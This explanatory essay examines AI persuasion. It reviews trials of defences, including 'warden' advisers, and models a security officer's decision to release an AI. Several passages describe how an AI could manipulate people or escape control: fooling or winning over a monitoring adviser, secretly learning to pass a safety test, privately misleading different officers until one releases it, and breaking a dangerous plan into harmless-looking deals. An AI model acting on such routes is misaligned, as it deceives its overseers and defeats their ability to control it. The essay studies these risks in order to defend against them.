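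Participants in that quiz also learned from experience, trusting Claude less after they firmly rejected one of its wrong answers. But they followed human persuaders' advice about 60% of the time both before and after firmly rejecting a wrong answer. Perhaps people doubt everything an AI says after one error but forgive the same error in a person.

This defence works only if the AI is caught lying while it still needs the person's trust. A better persuader could lie only once, about something the person cannot check, or return under another name, which is easier for software than for a human colleague.

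### Distance, delay and second opinions

The surest defence is to avoid the AI, but a person has to do so early. Costello and colleagues found that a single message tailored to the person's beliefs had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so someone who leaves after reading the first reply is not much safer than someone who stays. Avoiding the AI entirely also means giving up its benefits, and people whose job is to supervise one can't do it. A milder defence is to limit the AI's output. In the experiments with champion debaters, holding the AI to human speed and message length reduced its persuasive effect by about four points.

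A delay before acting gives persuasion time to fade. American law, for example, gives buyers three business days to cancel many door-to-door purchases. We can't tell from the AI experiments how much a delay that short would help, because they mostly measured fading over weeks or months. A few days may help less through fading than by letting a person calm down, sleep and talk to somebody, which is presumably why fraudsters insist on urgency. An AI could use the delay to keep persuading, so a waiting period works best if the target has no contact with it in the meantime.

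Checking by another channel means confirming a request in a way the persuader does not control, such as ringing a colleague on a number already on file. The target doesn't have to judge whether the request sounds honest, but does have to choose the channel. The hoax at the McDonald's in Kentucky ended when the assistant manager rang her boss herself. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong doubted an email about a secret payment, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The fraudsters controlled the call and had faked everyone else on it, and the employee sent about $25 million.

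A trusted friend or colleague can notice what the target misses, partly because the persuader has not been trying to persuade that person. Several of the restaurant hoaxes ended this way. The persuader's obvious response is to ask the target to keep the matter secret. The persuader could also try to persuade the friend or colleague, though persuading two people may be harder than persuading one.

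No published trial seems to have tested delays, call-backs or consulting a trusted friend against an AI persuader. The case for these defences rests on incidents like these and on the fact that they do not depend on the target seeing through the argument.

### AI advisers

A second AI could read the conversation as it happens and privately warn the person about manipulation. Three trials in 2026 tested such advisers. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had people make decisions with an AI that was secretly steering them, for instance towards the weaker of two job candidates or a fund with high fees. The "warden" could comment but not block anything. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a cartoon dog that barked at suspicious messages. Smith and colleagues built DISARM, which tagged manipulative replies and explained the tactic and the hidden motive behind them.

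| Adviser | People in trial | Measure | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warden | 120 | Decisions that went the AI's way | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Barking dog | 150, in five groups | Manipulative suggestions followed | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| DISARM | 488 | Shift in belief, in points | 15.3 | 3.3 |

The warden's result is the most useful for judging reliability because it concerns specific decisions and the warden saw only the conversation. The warden helped least with hiring, where the 19-point improvement could be due to chance. The percentages in the first two rows also include people who would have chosen the AI's option anyway, so the advisers may have removed a larger share of the AI's influence than the table shows.

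DISARM's figure is the largest but should be given the least weight, because DISARM simply displayed the tactic that the persuading AI had written down before each reply. When the researchers had an AI detect tactics from the conversation alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. The dog had to detect manipulation itself, using five broad techniques rather than 17 narrow ones. It missed about one in eight of the planned manipulations and raised about four alarms per person over messages the researchers had not planned as manipulative.

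When the AI was honest, the warden's false alarms made people 8.6 points less likely to make the choice that suited the task. The dog's warning was the only version in its trial that clearly reduced compliance. People who also had to write a reply to each warning did no better than those who could dismiss it.

An adviser might not need to be as capable as the persuader. In the human trial, the warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it was watching. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulations with AI models in place of people. The persuader succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. This is encouraging, but the simulated people were poor stand-ins for real ones. None of the trials seems to have told the persuader to fool the adviser, which a capable AI with its own goal would presumably try to do.

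Advisers that look for manipulative techniques may also miss effective persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often an AI used such techniques did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. An AI that persuades with well-chosen true facts might give the adviser nothing to flag, and the adviser's silence could then make the person less wary. Smith and colleagues worry that people may keep talking to a manipulative AI because they feel protected, a similar danger that they call a "protective honeypot".

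### Who vouches for the adviser?

People rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 after using it briefly. Whoever controls a warden can therefore use that trust to persuade people. A company that profits from its chatbot's recommendations has a motive to make the warden lenient. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue for a third-party warden built on a model that anyone can download. It could eventually run on the user's own device, which would also keep conversations private. But an attacker could download the model too, and practise against it until the warden raised no warnings.

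A persuader can also win over the adviser. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which an AI companion objected to a persuader's arguments and then accepted them. This helped persuade the participants. An adviser that objects at first and then gives way could therefore leave someone worse off than they would be without one.

An AI adviser that is loyal to its user may still be outmatched by a smarter AI. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, considers a "guardian-angel AI" that would compare offers from other AIs and negotiate for its user. He doubts that the two sides would stay evenly matched, because a smarter AI could find better deals and use the proceeds to extend its lead.

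One partial defence is for an adviser to give people evidence they can check, rather than a verdict they have to trust. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) used this approach to debrief people whom an AI had misled. A second AI read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim, but it also had the persuader's secret instructions, which a real adviser wouldn't have.

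### Combining defences

Since each defence lets a good deal through, it makes sense to use several. Suppose a persuader succeeds 60% of the time against an unprotected person, and each of two checks stops half of the successes that reach it. This is roughly what the warden achieved. One check leaves 30%, and a second independent check leaves 15%:

0.60 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

If both checks fail for the same reason, the second stops nothing that the first let through, so 30% still get through. This might happen with two AI advisers built on the same model, or with a phone call and an email that both go to an impostor. Most real pairs of checks will fall between this case and fully independent failure.

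A better persuader could convince more people, make the checks less effective, or do both:

| Persuader | No checks | Two independent checks | Two checks with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinces 60%, each check stops half | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Convinces everyone, each check stops half | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| Convinces everyone, each check stops a quarter | 100% | 56% | 75% |

Two independent checks limit even a perfectly convincing persuader to a 25% chance of success, as long as the checks keep their strength. The persuader gains much more if it can also weaken the checks, so it matters whether a check depends on someone being hard to convince.

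Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. At 15% per attempt, a persuader that makes five independent attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. Checks help much more if they also raise an alarm. In the first row, 15% of attempts succeed and the two checks stop another 45%. If every stopped attempt ends the whole campaign, the persuader succeeds only about one time in four (15 / 60), however many times it is willing to try.

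### Inside or outside the mind

Warnings, training and experience are cheap, and people can use them in conversations that no institution oversees. But they rely on the target's judgement, which is what the persuader is trying to influence. Call-backs, waiting periods and second signatures can work even if the target believes everything the persuader says.

Procedural rules protect a persuaded person only if that person cannot waive them. A rule to "ring back if anything seems odd" still depends on the person's judgement, and a persuaded person will think that nothing seems odd. AI advisers depend on it less because they can spot problems for the person, but the person still has to listen. People may also not get any better at spotting problems themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking with an AI corrected people's false beliefs but gave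 them no lasting skill at spotting others.

Researchers have tested the inner defences mostly on opinions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that best changed opinions were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. A warning that halves a shift in opinion may therefore be more or less effective at stopping somebody from signing, paying or handing over a password. Outer defences directly target the action, but hardly anyone has tested them against an AI.

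Neither kind offers much protection against an offer that is good for the person who accepts it. Binder points to Lyndon Johnson, who gained great power in the US Senate in the 1950s by arranging trades that left other senators better off. Many of them dealt with him even though they already disliked and distrusted him, so a warning would have added little. An AI that offered such trades could succeed even if it told the truth and let people wait three days and phone anyone they liked. Requiring a second signature would also fail if the deal benefited the second signer, who would then have the same reason to accept it.

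## Could a far more capable AI get past today's limits?

A far more capable AI could probably get people to act much more often than today's models do, though perhaps not by arguing better. It could offer people things they want, fake the evidence they rely on, and keep trying for months. Little evidence suggests that special words or images would let it control people. Someone who understood what it was doing would rarely agree to anything they initially thought was almost certainly a mistake.

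### Words that make people do the unthinkable

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says, and no experiment suggests he is wrong.

But ten words is a very demanding test. In March 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, a religious group in California, killed themselves because they believed it would take them to a spacecraft. Some had belonged to the group for about 20 years, so words can get some people to do even this if they listen for long enough. But these members had stayed while many others left, so their deaths don't show that the group's leaders could have persuaded Caplan.

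An AI that can only talk is a bit like a chess engine that starts without some of its pieces. If enough are missing, even a superhuman engine loses to an ordinary player, but a version of the Leela engine trained to play without its queen has beaten grandmasters in fast games. We don't know how much of a handicap it is for a persuader to have no body, money or friends, so we can't conclude from the comparison whether a far more capable AI could overcome it.

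The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reportedly won three of five "AI box" games, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The games prove little, because the players kept their conversations secret and the losers knew that no real AI would get out.

Prisons are a better test, because staff have real duties and inmates have years to try to persuade them. Few inmates talk their way out. But in 2015, Joyce Mitchell, a tailor shop supervisor at a maximum-security prison in New York, smuggled in hacksaw blades for two murderers she had grown close to, and the men used the blades to escape.

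### Resistance shaped by evolution

Evolution may have left little room to improve on human persuasion. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a LessWrong post about AI and political power, pointed out that persuading others has long helped people have children, while doing mathematics has not, and so expected superhuman persuasion to arrive long after superhuman mathematics. Listeners have evolved too, as Mercier argues, so any trick that worked on everybody should have died out long ago.

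The best reply is that our ancestors only had to deal with other humans, so they learned to read signs that are hard for a human to fake. A long, thoughtful answer used to mean that somebody had taken trouble over it, but an AI can write one in seconds. None of our ancestors met a persuader that could hold a million private conversations at once and remember them all. The AI victories over champion debaters are also evidence against the commenter's prediction, at least for opinions on policy.

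People also adapt within their own lifetimes. The post recounts a friend's objection that a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next, whereas a society notices strange events and resists. Many frauds do work less well once everyone has heard of them. But this protects the first people an AI targets less than it protects the rest of society, because they have no earlier victims to learn from.

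### Practising on people

Persuasion is much harder for an AI to practise than chess. A chess engine can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won, but a transcript rarely shows whether a conversation changed anyone's behaviour a month later. Language models learn mostly from text people have written and from ratings of their answers, which may teach them to predict what people will say without teaching them how to change it.

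Conversations with measured results are therefore valuable. AISI does not let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a persuasive AI.

For opinions, though, a company could buy the data. At £12 an hour, 14 minutes of a participant's time costs £2.80, so a million conversations would cost roughly £3 million. Companies that run chatbots also have logs in which some users say they have changed their minds, and advertisers can see who bought what. The models that beat the debaters were given only instructions, with no special training in persuasion for the experiment, so some of their skill may also come from general ability.

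The shortage is much more serious for requests that demand a lot of the person. An AI learning to get engineers to betray their employers would have few to practise on and might wait months for each result, and any failure could expose it. It could practise on simulated people, but it might then learn tricks that work only on the simulation.

This may help explain why AI has not yet transformed persuasion outside the laboratory. Linch places mid-2026 models between professionals and the best humans in laboratory tests, but between ordinary people and professionals in real life, where persuasion includes building long relationships and movements. One reason for the lower real-life rating is that people in persuasion-heavy jobs use AI about as much as other office workers and far less than programmers. Habit, regulation or customers' dislike of chatbots could also explain that usage pattern.

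Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. If automated research comes first, AI systems might find a way around the shortage of data.

### How much can anyone read?

Today's AI seems to owe its lead over human persuaders to the number of claims it makes, and people can take in only so many. In the throttling experiment, going from about 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. If the effect keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of claims, each further gain of 4.2 points needs about three times as many. The number needed to add another 14 points would be

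37 × (37/12)^(14/4.2) ≈ 1,580.

The AI wrote about 52 words for each claim, so the text would soon become very long:

| Claims | Extra shift (points) | Words | Reading time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 1,900 | 8 minutes |
| 114 | 4.2 | 5,900 | 25 minutes |
| 350 | 8.4 | 18,000 | 1¼ hours |
| 1,580 | 14 | 82,000 | 5¾ hours |

To double its effect, the AI would have to get people to read a book's worth of text. This extrapolates to about 40 times as many claims as the experiment tested, so the numbers are only illustrative. People would probably stop reading, or stop caring, long before the end.

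A better persuader could instead make each claim more persuasive. The coached debaters moved people 9.7 points with only four or five claims. If an AI's claims were each as effective as theirs, the same formula would give it about 18 points with 37 claims, only modestly more than the 14 it achieved.

But some claims have a far larger effect than the formula allows. Nearly everyone who believes the five words "The building is on fire" will leave. An AI that knew a person well might find a claim that matters as much to them, such as "Your business partner is stealing from you." So the limit on reading time matters most in policy debates, where no single fact settles the question, and least when one believable fact would change what a person does.

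Speech and video could also help an AI get past the limit on reading, but probably only a little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

### Combining the strengths of many persuaders

A person unmoved by a preacher may be persuaded by a charming salesman, and vice versa. A single AI could in principle use both approaches, and every other approach that has ever worked. Even if it were no better at any of them than the best human, it could persuade many more people than any one human does.

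How much an AI would gain by matching its style to each person depends on how much the groups open to each style overlap, as with the religious movements. If ten styles each worked on 10% of people, independently of one another, an AI that chose a style at random would succeed 10% of the time with one attempt per person. An AI that always knew which style, if any, would work would succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

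Current evidence suggests that tailoring messages to each person or relying less on facts adds little persuasive power, at least in short chats. Tailoring messages to what the AI knew about each person added less than a point. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones led by facts. But nobody has tested an AI that knows someone as well as a close friend does.

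A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI with enough information might simulate its target, try out thousands of arguments on the simulation, and use the one that worked best. Another commenter finds this hard to refute but doubts that arguments are what matters. The cult leader Charles Manson controlled his followers partly with drugs and power games, while the musician Daryl Davis, who is Black, got members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave by befriending them. The same words can also have quite different effects when they come from a large, frightening man, a child or a chatbot.

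Simulations will also contain errors. If an AI tests thousands of arguments on an imperfect copy of someone, the one that works best may exploit a flaw in the copy rather than in the person. The AI could correct the copy by trying arguments on the real person, but each failure might make them more suspicious.

An AI could also keep trying for months. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's opinion by 13 points, and a third of the accumulated shift remains after a month, roughly as in the election experiments. With one conversation a month, the total shift right after each conversation levels off at 13 / (1 − 1/3), or about 20 points. With four a month, about 76% of the shift remains by the next conversation, and the total levels off at 13 / (1 − 0.76), or about 54 points.

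That would be an enormous effect, but the calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. By then the AI would have used its best arguments, and the person might be tired of the subject. Repetition in the quiz experiment made people trust the AI less, and eight weeks of hints about basic income had almost no effect. Persistence could make a large difference or very little, and we won't know which until somebody tests repeated open conversations.

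*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* makes a stronger case that patience helps when the AI can choose whom to work with. Lenin failed for years before war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could likewise wait, or back many ambitious people and concentrate on those who make progress. This might well win it a powerful ally eventually, but it would be much less useful if the AI had to persuade a particular security officer within days.

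### Exploiting perception and habit

Researchers can make an image-recognition network label an elephant as a clock by changing the pixels so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong. They call such pictures adversarial images. If human brains had similar weaknesses, an AI might be able to influence us through pictures or sounds without making any argument.

People are slightly susceptible to pictures altered to fool neural networks. In experiments reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people who glimpsed such pictures were more likely to choose the wrong answer. When neither answer was right, the alterations also influenced which one people chose, so they did more than make the pictures harder to see.

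In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) let people look at pictures for as long as they liked. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people saw two almost identical versions of a picture and chose which looked more like a cat, for example. The researchers had altered at least one version so that neural networks would rate it as more or less catlike. People's choices matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Because people had almost nothing else to base their choices on, the effect gives no reason to think that such changes would make them mistake one object for another, such as an elephant for a clock.

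Other researchers doubt that people and networks share much of this weakness. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people often agreed with networks only by making educated guesses from features such as colour. When the experimenters controlled for this and other design details, agreement fell almost to chance.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used pairs of networks to generate pictures that the two networks would confidently assign to different categories. People agreed with each of the four networks tested no more often than chance, although they were fairly consistent in their own answers. An AI that used such networks as a substitute for human vision would therefore often target weaknesses that people don't have.

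Openly attractive pictures work better. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) reports that people were substantially more likely to choose options whose images an AI had optimized. When three optimization methods competed, each won between 48% and 52% of the time. These results look more like good advertising than a way of bypassing people's judgment.

Habits of choice seem easier to exploit. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an AI to steer people in a simple game. In each round, a player picked the left or right square and sometimes won one cent. The AI's goal was to get players to pick one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. It learned to assign the target square's rewards in rounds when players were likely to pick that square, and the other square's rewards in rounds when players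 were unlikely to pick it.

The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had favoured neither square. The AI changed 40% of the choices that would have gone the other way, according to the persuasion-rate formula, (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50).

It managed this without practising on people. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 earlier players. The AI then practised on that network and got it to pick the target square 76.4% of the time. The AI was only about six percentage points less successful with real people, so practising on simulated people can work for a simple task. But the simulation has to resemble people. An AI that had practised against a standard learning algorithm got the network to pick the target square only 58.1% of the time.

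Dezfouli and colleagues also tried two other games:

- Players had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones. By choosing when the rare shapes appeared, the AI raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 rounds.
- Players could invest money with the AI for ten rounds. It received three times what they invested and decided how much to return. It returned a lot at first to win their trust, then much less, and nothing in the last round.

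The investment game is the most worrying, because the AI learned by itself how to build trust and then exploit it. But all three games were played for pennies. In the first, players had no reason to choose left over right, and the AI controlled every reward they received. An AI that manages someone's email and news would have some of that control, but a person asked to commit a crime has strong reasons of their own to refuse.

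### What could it make a rational person do?

Suppose none of these tricks works, and the AI has to persuade someone who weighs evidence perfectly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculate the most it could influence that person.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge initially thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, and convicts if the evidence raises this to at least 50%. The prosecutor decides what to investigate but must report the result honestly, and the judge knows the prosecutor has designed the investigation to get convictions.

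If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, an investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

No investigation can do better than 60%. A rational person's belief, averaged over all the results they might see, has to equal the belief they started with. If they expected the evidence to make them more confident on average, they should already be more confident. Call the starting belief p, the belief needed for action t, and the probability of action s. The person holds a belief of at least t whenever they act, so s × t cannot be more than p, and

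s ≤ p / t.

For the judge, this gives 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%.

Suppose a security officer thinks there is a 1% chance that releasing an AI would be safe, and would release it only if at least 90% sure. The AI's chance of persuading the officer to release it is then at most 0.01 / 0.9, or about 1.1%.

The limit is even stricter if the AI is dangerous. Suppose that 100,000 such decisions involve 1,000 safe AIs and 99,000 dangerous ones. Even if the officer releases all the safe ones, at most 111 dangerous ones can get out with them, because any more would bring the safe share of released AIs below 90%. A dangerous AI therefore has only about a 1 in 900 chance of release, while a safe one might succeed every time. So an officer who reasons perfectly is well protected against false claims but can still accept true ones.

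The AI can't know its odds of success from the officer's starting belief alone, because it may have better information than the officer. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the model to people who start with different beliefs.

Kamenica (2019) points out that the prosecutor can do just as well without the seemingly unrealistic rule that they must report everything. The prosecutor can publicly choose how much to find out, then decide which verifiable facts to reveal. A rational target will trust the AI less if they can't verify what it tells them, so the AI still can't beat the limit.

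A persuader who reaches the limit leaves the target only just convinced. The judge is exactly undecided about each defendant she convicts, so any further doubt would change her mind. A second opinion is therefore more useful than if the prosecutor had convinced her completely.

### Why the limit can fail

The limit holds only if the target understands how the AI chooses its evidence. To go from 1% to 90% confidence that the AI is safe, the officer needs evidence that is 891 times as likely to appear if it is safe as if it is dangerous. Suppose a safety test passes every safe AI, and the officer believes it passes only one in 1,000 dangerous ones. After a pass, the officer will be 91% sure that the AI is safe. But if the AI has secretly learned to pass every time, it will always get out. The officer's reasoning is sound but rests on a false belief about the test, much as the restaurant managers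 were wrong about who was phoning them.

A far more capable AI would probably be better at producing evidence that people wrongly think is hard to fake. This may matter more than eloquence. A cautious officer could respond by trusting every test less, but might then never believe that any AI was safe.

Real decisions are also more complicated than a trial with two possible verdicts. In *Bayesian persuasion*, Tadepalli applies the model to persuasive AI but expects that in most cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world. An AI might raise a possibility that the officer had never considered and so had never assigned a probability.

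Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out payments and anything else that changes what the target gets from each choice. Suppose releasing a safe AI is worth 1 unit to the officer, while releasing a dangerous one costs 9. The officer then needs to be 9 / (1 + 9), or 90%, sure. A personal benefit of b units for releasing the AI, whether or not it is safe, reduces this to (9 − b) / 10:

| Personal benefit | Confidence needed | Highest possible success rate |
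|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 8.9 | 1% | 100% |

Even a large benefit doesn't help much until it nearly covers the officer's expected loss. Beyond that point, the officer agrees without any evidence. Someone who regards the release of a dangerous AI as a catastrophe would need a far larger benefit, and for some people no benefit may be large enough.

### Offering people real benefits

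An AI does not have to provide these benefits from its own resources. Binder compares a skilled persuader to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and profits from the difference between the two prices. Sellers do not have to wait for a buyer, so everyone gains. A persuader can similarly connect people with others who have what they want, and take a cut in money, information or influence.

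Lyndon Johnson's trades in the Senate worked this way. When he became the Democratic leader in 1953, the job carried plenty of blame and little formal power, and the two previous leaders had both lost their seats. Committee places went largely by seniority, so many senators sat on committees that did not suit them. Johnson treated all 203 places as tradable. He also found out who needed campaign money, who needed a bill to pass, and who only needed to be seen voting for it. Senators knew whom to thank for their new committees, and that Johnson might be less helpful next time if they displeased him.

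A broker like this can find deals that the people involved would miss. If Ann wants Bob's place, Bob wants Carol's and Carol wants Ann's, no two of them can usefully swap, but all three gain if somebody arranges a three-way swap. With 203 places there are about 20,000 possible pairs and 1.4 million possible groups of three. Johnson could consider only a tiny fraction of them, while an AI could search them all. It could do the same for millions of people outside the Senate, and could also solve many of their problems directly. People would then tell it more about what they wanted, which would help it find more deals.

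Binder regards this as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since manipulation could only add to it. It is the strongest argument that an AI could be very persuasive, because it doesn't depend on any undiscovered weakness in human minds. But it doesn't show that an AI could get anyone to do anything, because some requests, such as helping to kill one's own family, would leave almost nobody better off, whatever the AI offered in return. An AI might get round this by dividing a dangerous plan into many harmless-looking deals, so that one person gives it access to a calendar, another rents it a server, and neither knows about the other.

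Johnson's power also depended on his position. He lost most of his hold over the Senate soon after he left it to become vice-president in 1961, although he was presumably still just as good at spotting a deal. An AI would also need access to many people and something to bargain with. Rival AIs could limit its share of the gains by offering better terms, if they were capable enough to compete.

Even people who see the danger may have little reason to refuse a good deal. Someone who refuses loses all of its benefit and does almost nothing to stop the AI from gaining power if everyone else accepts.

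## Is a group harder to persuade than one person?

A group can be much harder or much easier to persuade than its members are individually, depending on how many of them must agree, how alike they are, and whether the persuader can speak to each of them privately. Requiring everyone to agree usually protects the group most, but it protects less if the members share an adviser or a weakness. A persuader that sends private messages can win a majority vote more often than it could convince any single member, though this can backfire if the members compare messages. These conclusions come from arithmetic and economic models, which leave out much of what happens in real groups, such as the pressure to conform.

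### Counting votes

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of persuading each of twelve jurors, and the jurors' decisions are statistically independent. If all twelve must agree, the AI's chance of success is 0.9¹², or 28%. To have a 90% chance of persuading the whole jury, it would need a 99.1% chance with each juror.

A large group helps if the AI needs to persuade only one member, as with the 500 employees. If the AI has a 5% chance of persuading each of 50 people, it has a 92% chance of persuading at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

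A majority vote can work either way. With five members, of whom three must agree, an AI that persuades each member with probability p succeeds with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

This is 84% if p is 70%, but only 16% if p is 30%. The table compares the three rules for a group of five:

| Chance with each member | Any one of five | Three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
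| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

The pattern is stronger in larger groups. If a group has 51 independent members and decides by majority vote, an AI that persuades each member 30% of the time has less than a 1% chance of winning the vote, while one that persuades each member 70% of the time has more than a 99% chance. So a large assembly might seem almost impossible to persuade, but offer almost no protection once AI becomes moderately more persuasive.

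Averages can also mislead when some members are harder to persuade than others. If the AI has a 99% chance of persuading each of eleven jurors and a 10% chance with the twelfth, its average chance is about 92%. Twelve identical jurors with that average would all agree 35% of the time, but this jury would all agree only 9% of the time. A single stubborn member therefore greatly reduces the AI's chance of success when everyone must agree, but barely affects it when a majority is enough.

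### When members think alike

Real members rarely decide independently. They may read the same news, trust the same colleague or consult the same AI model. Suppose that half the time something they share decides the matter for all of them at once, and the other half they decide independently. The AI's chance of success is then halfway between its chance with independent members and its chance with one person:

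| What the AI needs | Independent members | Shared influence half the time | Members always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of twelve, 90% each | 28% | 59% | 90% |
| Three of five, 70% each | 84% | 77% | 70% |
| Three of five, 30% each | 16% | 23% | 30% |
| Any one of fifty, 5% each | 92% | 49% | 5% |

In the last column, the group is as hard to persuade as one person, whatever its size or voting rule. Similarity between members therefore makes a unanimity rule less protective, but it helps an organisation that would be in trouble if even one employee gave in. If a company's 50 engineers all had the same excellent training, they might all resist, but an AI that found a blind spot they shared could persuade them all.

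Experiments that test people one at a time can't show which column a particular board or cabinet is closest to. Researchers would have to test whether the same persuader tends to succeed with all the members or fail with all of them.

### Telling each member something different

So far, the AI's chance of persuading each member has been fixed. But an AI that can talk to every member separately at the same time can also choose whom to mislead and when.

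The rational judge described earlier starts out 30% sure of guilt and convicts when at least 50% sure, so the judge convicts at most 60% of the time. The example can be extended to three such judges, who each vote based on their own belief.

If all three see the same evidence, they reach the same belief and vote together. The prosecutor's best success rate is still 60%, whether conviction takes one vote, two or three. *Persuasion in Networks* (2024) similarly treats sending public messages to voters as equivalent to persuading a single person.

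The prosecutor may do better by showing each judge separate evidence in private. Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty, and suppose that two votes are enough to convict:

1. For the 30 guilty defendants, all three judges see incriminating evidence and vote to convict.
2. As in the single-judge case, each judge can also see incriminating evidence against up to 30 innocent defendants and still be willing to convict.
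3. The prosecutor can therefore mislead a judge 90 times in total, 30 times for each of the three.
4. Each wrongful conviction requires misleading only two judges, so there can be 45 of them. The prosecutor shows the remaining judge the truth, and varies which judge that is.
5. This makes 30 + 45 = 75 convictions.

If all three judges have to agree, each wrongful conviction uses up three of the 90 opportunities instead of two. There can then be only 30 of them, and the success rate is back to 60%. With n judges, of whom k must vote to convict, the highest success rate is

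0.3 × (1 + n/k),

up to a maximum of 100%.

| Votes needed | Wrongful convictions per 100 defendants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of three | 30 | 60% |
| Two of three | 45 | 75% |
| Three of five | 50 | 80% |
| 51 of 101 | 59 | 89% |
| One of three | 70 | 100% |

When a bare majority is enough to convict, n/k approaches 2 as the group grows, and the success rate approaches 90%. The prosecutor gains by no longer misleading judges whose votes are unnecessary, not because any judge has become easier to persuade. In every row except the last, each judge still votes to convict 60 times and is right in half of those cases.

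The gain depends on how sure people need to be. For a starting belief p and a required belief t, the formula becomes

p × (1 + (n/k) × (1 − t)/t).

If every security officer in a group is like the earlier one, starting out 1% sure that releasing an AI is safe and needing to be 90% sure, the AI has a 1.1% chance of being released when all of them must agree and about a 1.2% chance when a bare majority is enough. But if any one of 500 officers could release it alone, its chance would be 57%, because it could privately mislead a different officer each time. With people this cautious, private messages are dangerous mainly when the AI needs to persuade very few of them.

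The advantage of private messages can be much larger when voters want different things. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example with seven voters in which a candidate is certain to win with private messages and certain to lose with public ones, because no single message would win over four voters.

### When voters consider whether their vote matters

The judges above vote for what they believe. A more calculating judge would notice that her vote matters only when the other two disagree. In the two-vote scheme, all three judges see incriminating evidence when the defendant is guilty, so the other two disagree only when the defendant is innocent. If they disagree and she sees incriminating evidence, the prosecutor must have misled her and one of them, so she should acquit.

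The scheme therefore fails against judges who reason this way. *Persuading Strategic Voters* similarly finds, more generally, that private messages help a persuader if people vote for what they believe, but that it is in nobody's interest to vote that way under the persuader's best scheme.

If all three judges must agree to convict, the prosecutor still gets a 60% conviction rate despite this reasoning. A judge's vote then matters only when the other two vote to convict, and they do that exactly when she also sees incriminating evidence. Half of the defendants in those cases are guilty, so she is still willing to convict.

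A persuader can also exploit this kind of reasoning. *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) shows that if a group does not require unanimity, a persuader can make approval as close to certain as it likes, provided it can base its message to each member on everything that matters to any of them.

The trick works like this for three judges and a two-vote rule. Take 1,000 defendants, of whom 300 are guilty. The prosecutor privately recommends conviction to all three judges in every case but four:

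- For three of the guilty defendants, only two judges get a recommendation to convict.
- For one of the innocent defendants, only one judge does.

Suppose the other judges follow their recommendations. A judge with a recommendation to convict knows that her vote matters only if exactly one other judge votes to convict. This happens only for the three guilty defendants, so she convicts. A judge with a recommendation to acquit knows that her vote matters only for the one innocent defendant, so she acquits. The judges convict 999 people, including 699 innocent ones, although no judge could do better by changing her vote.

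It is hard to imagine real judges voting to convict a defendant they were about 70% sure was innocent, merely because each judge's vote would almost never matter. Chan, Li and Wang (2015), in *Discriminatory Persuasion*, rule out such schemes by assuming that the more members a persuader wins over, the stronger the combined evidence must be. They find that private messages still beat public ones under a majority rule. The persuader can give easily convinced judges weaker evidence than a sceptic would need, and also win over some judges who are harder to convince. No judge knows exactly which majority she belongs to, so she can't work out everything the others must have seen.

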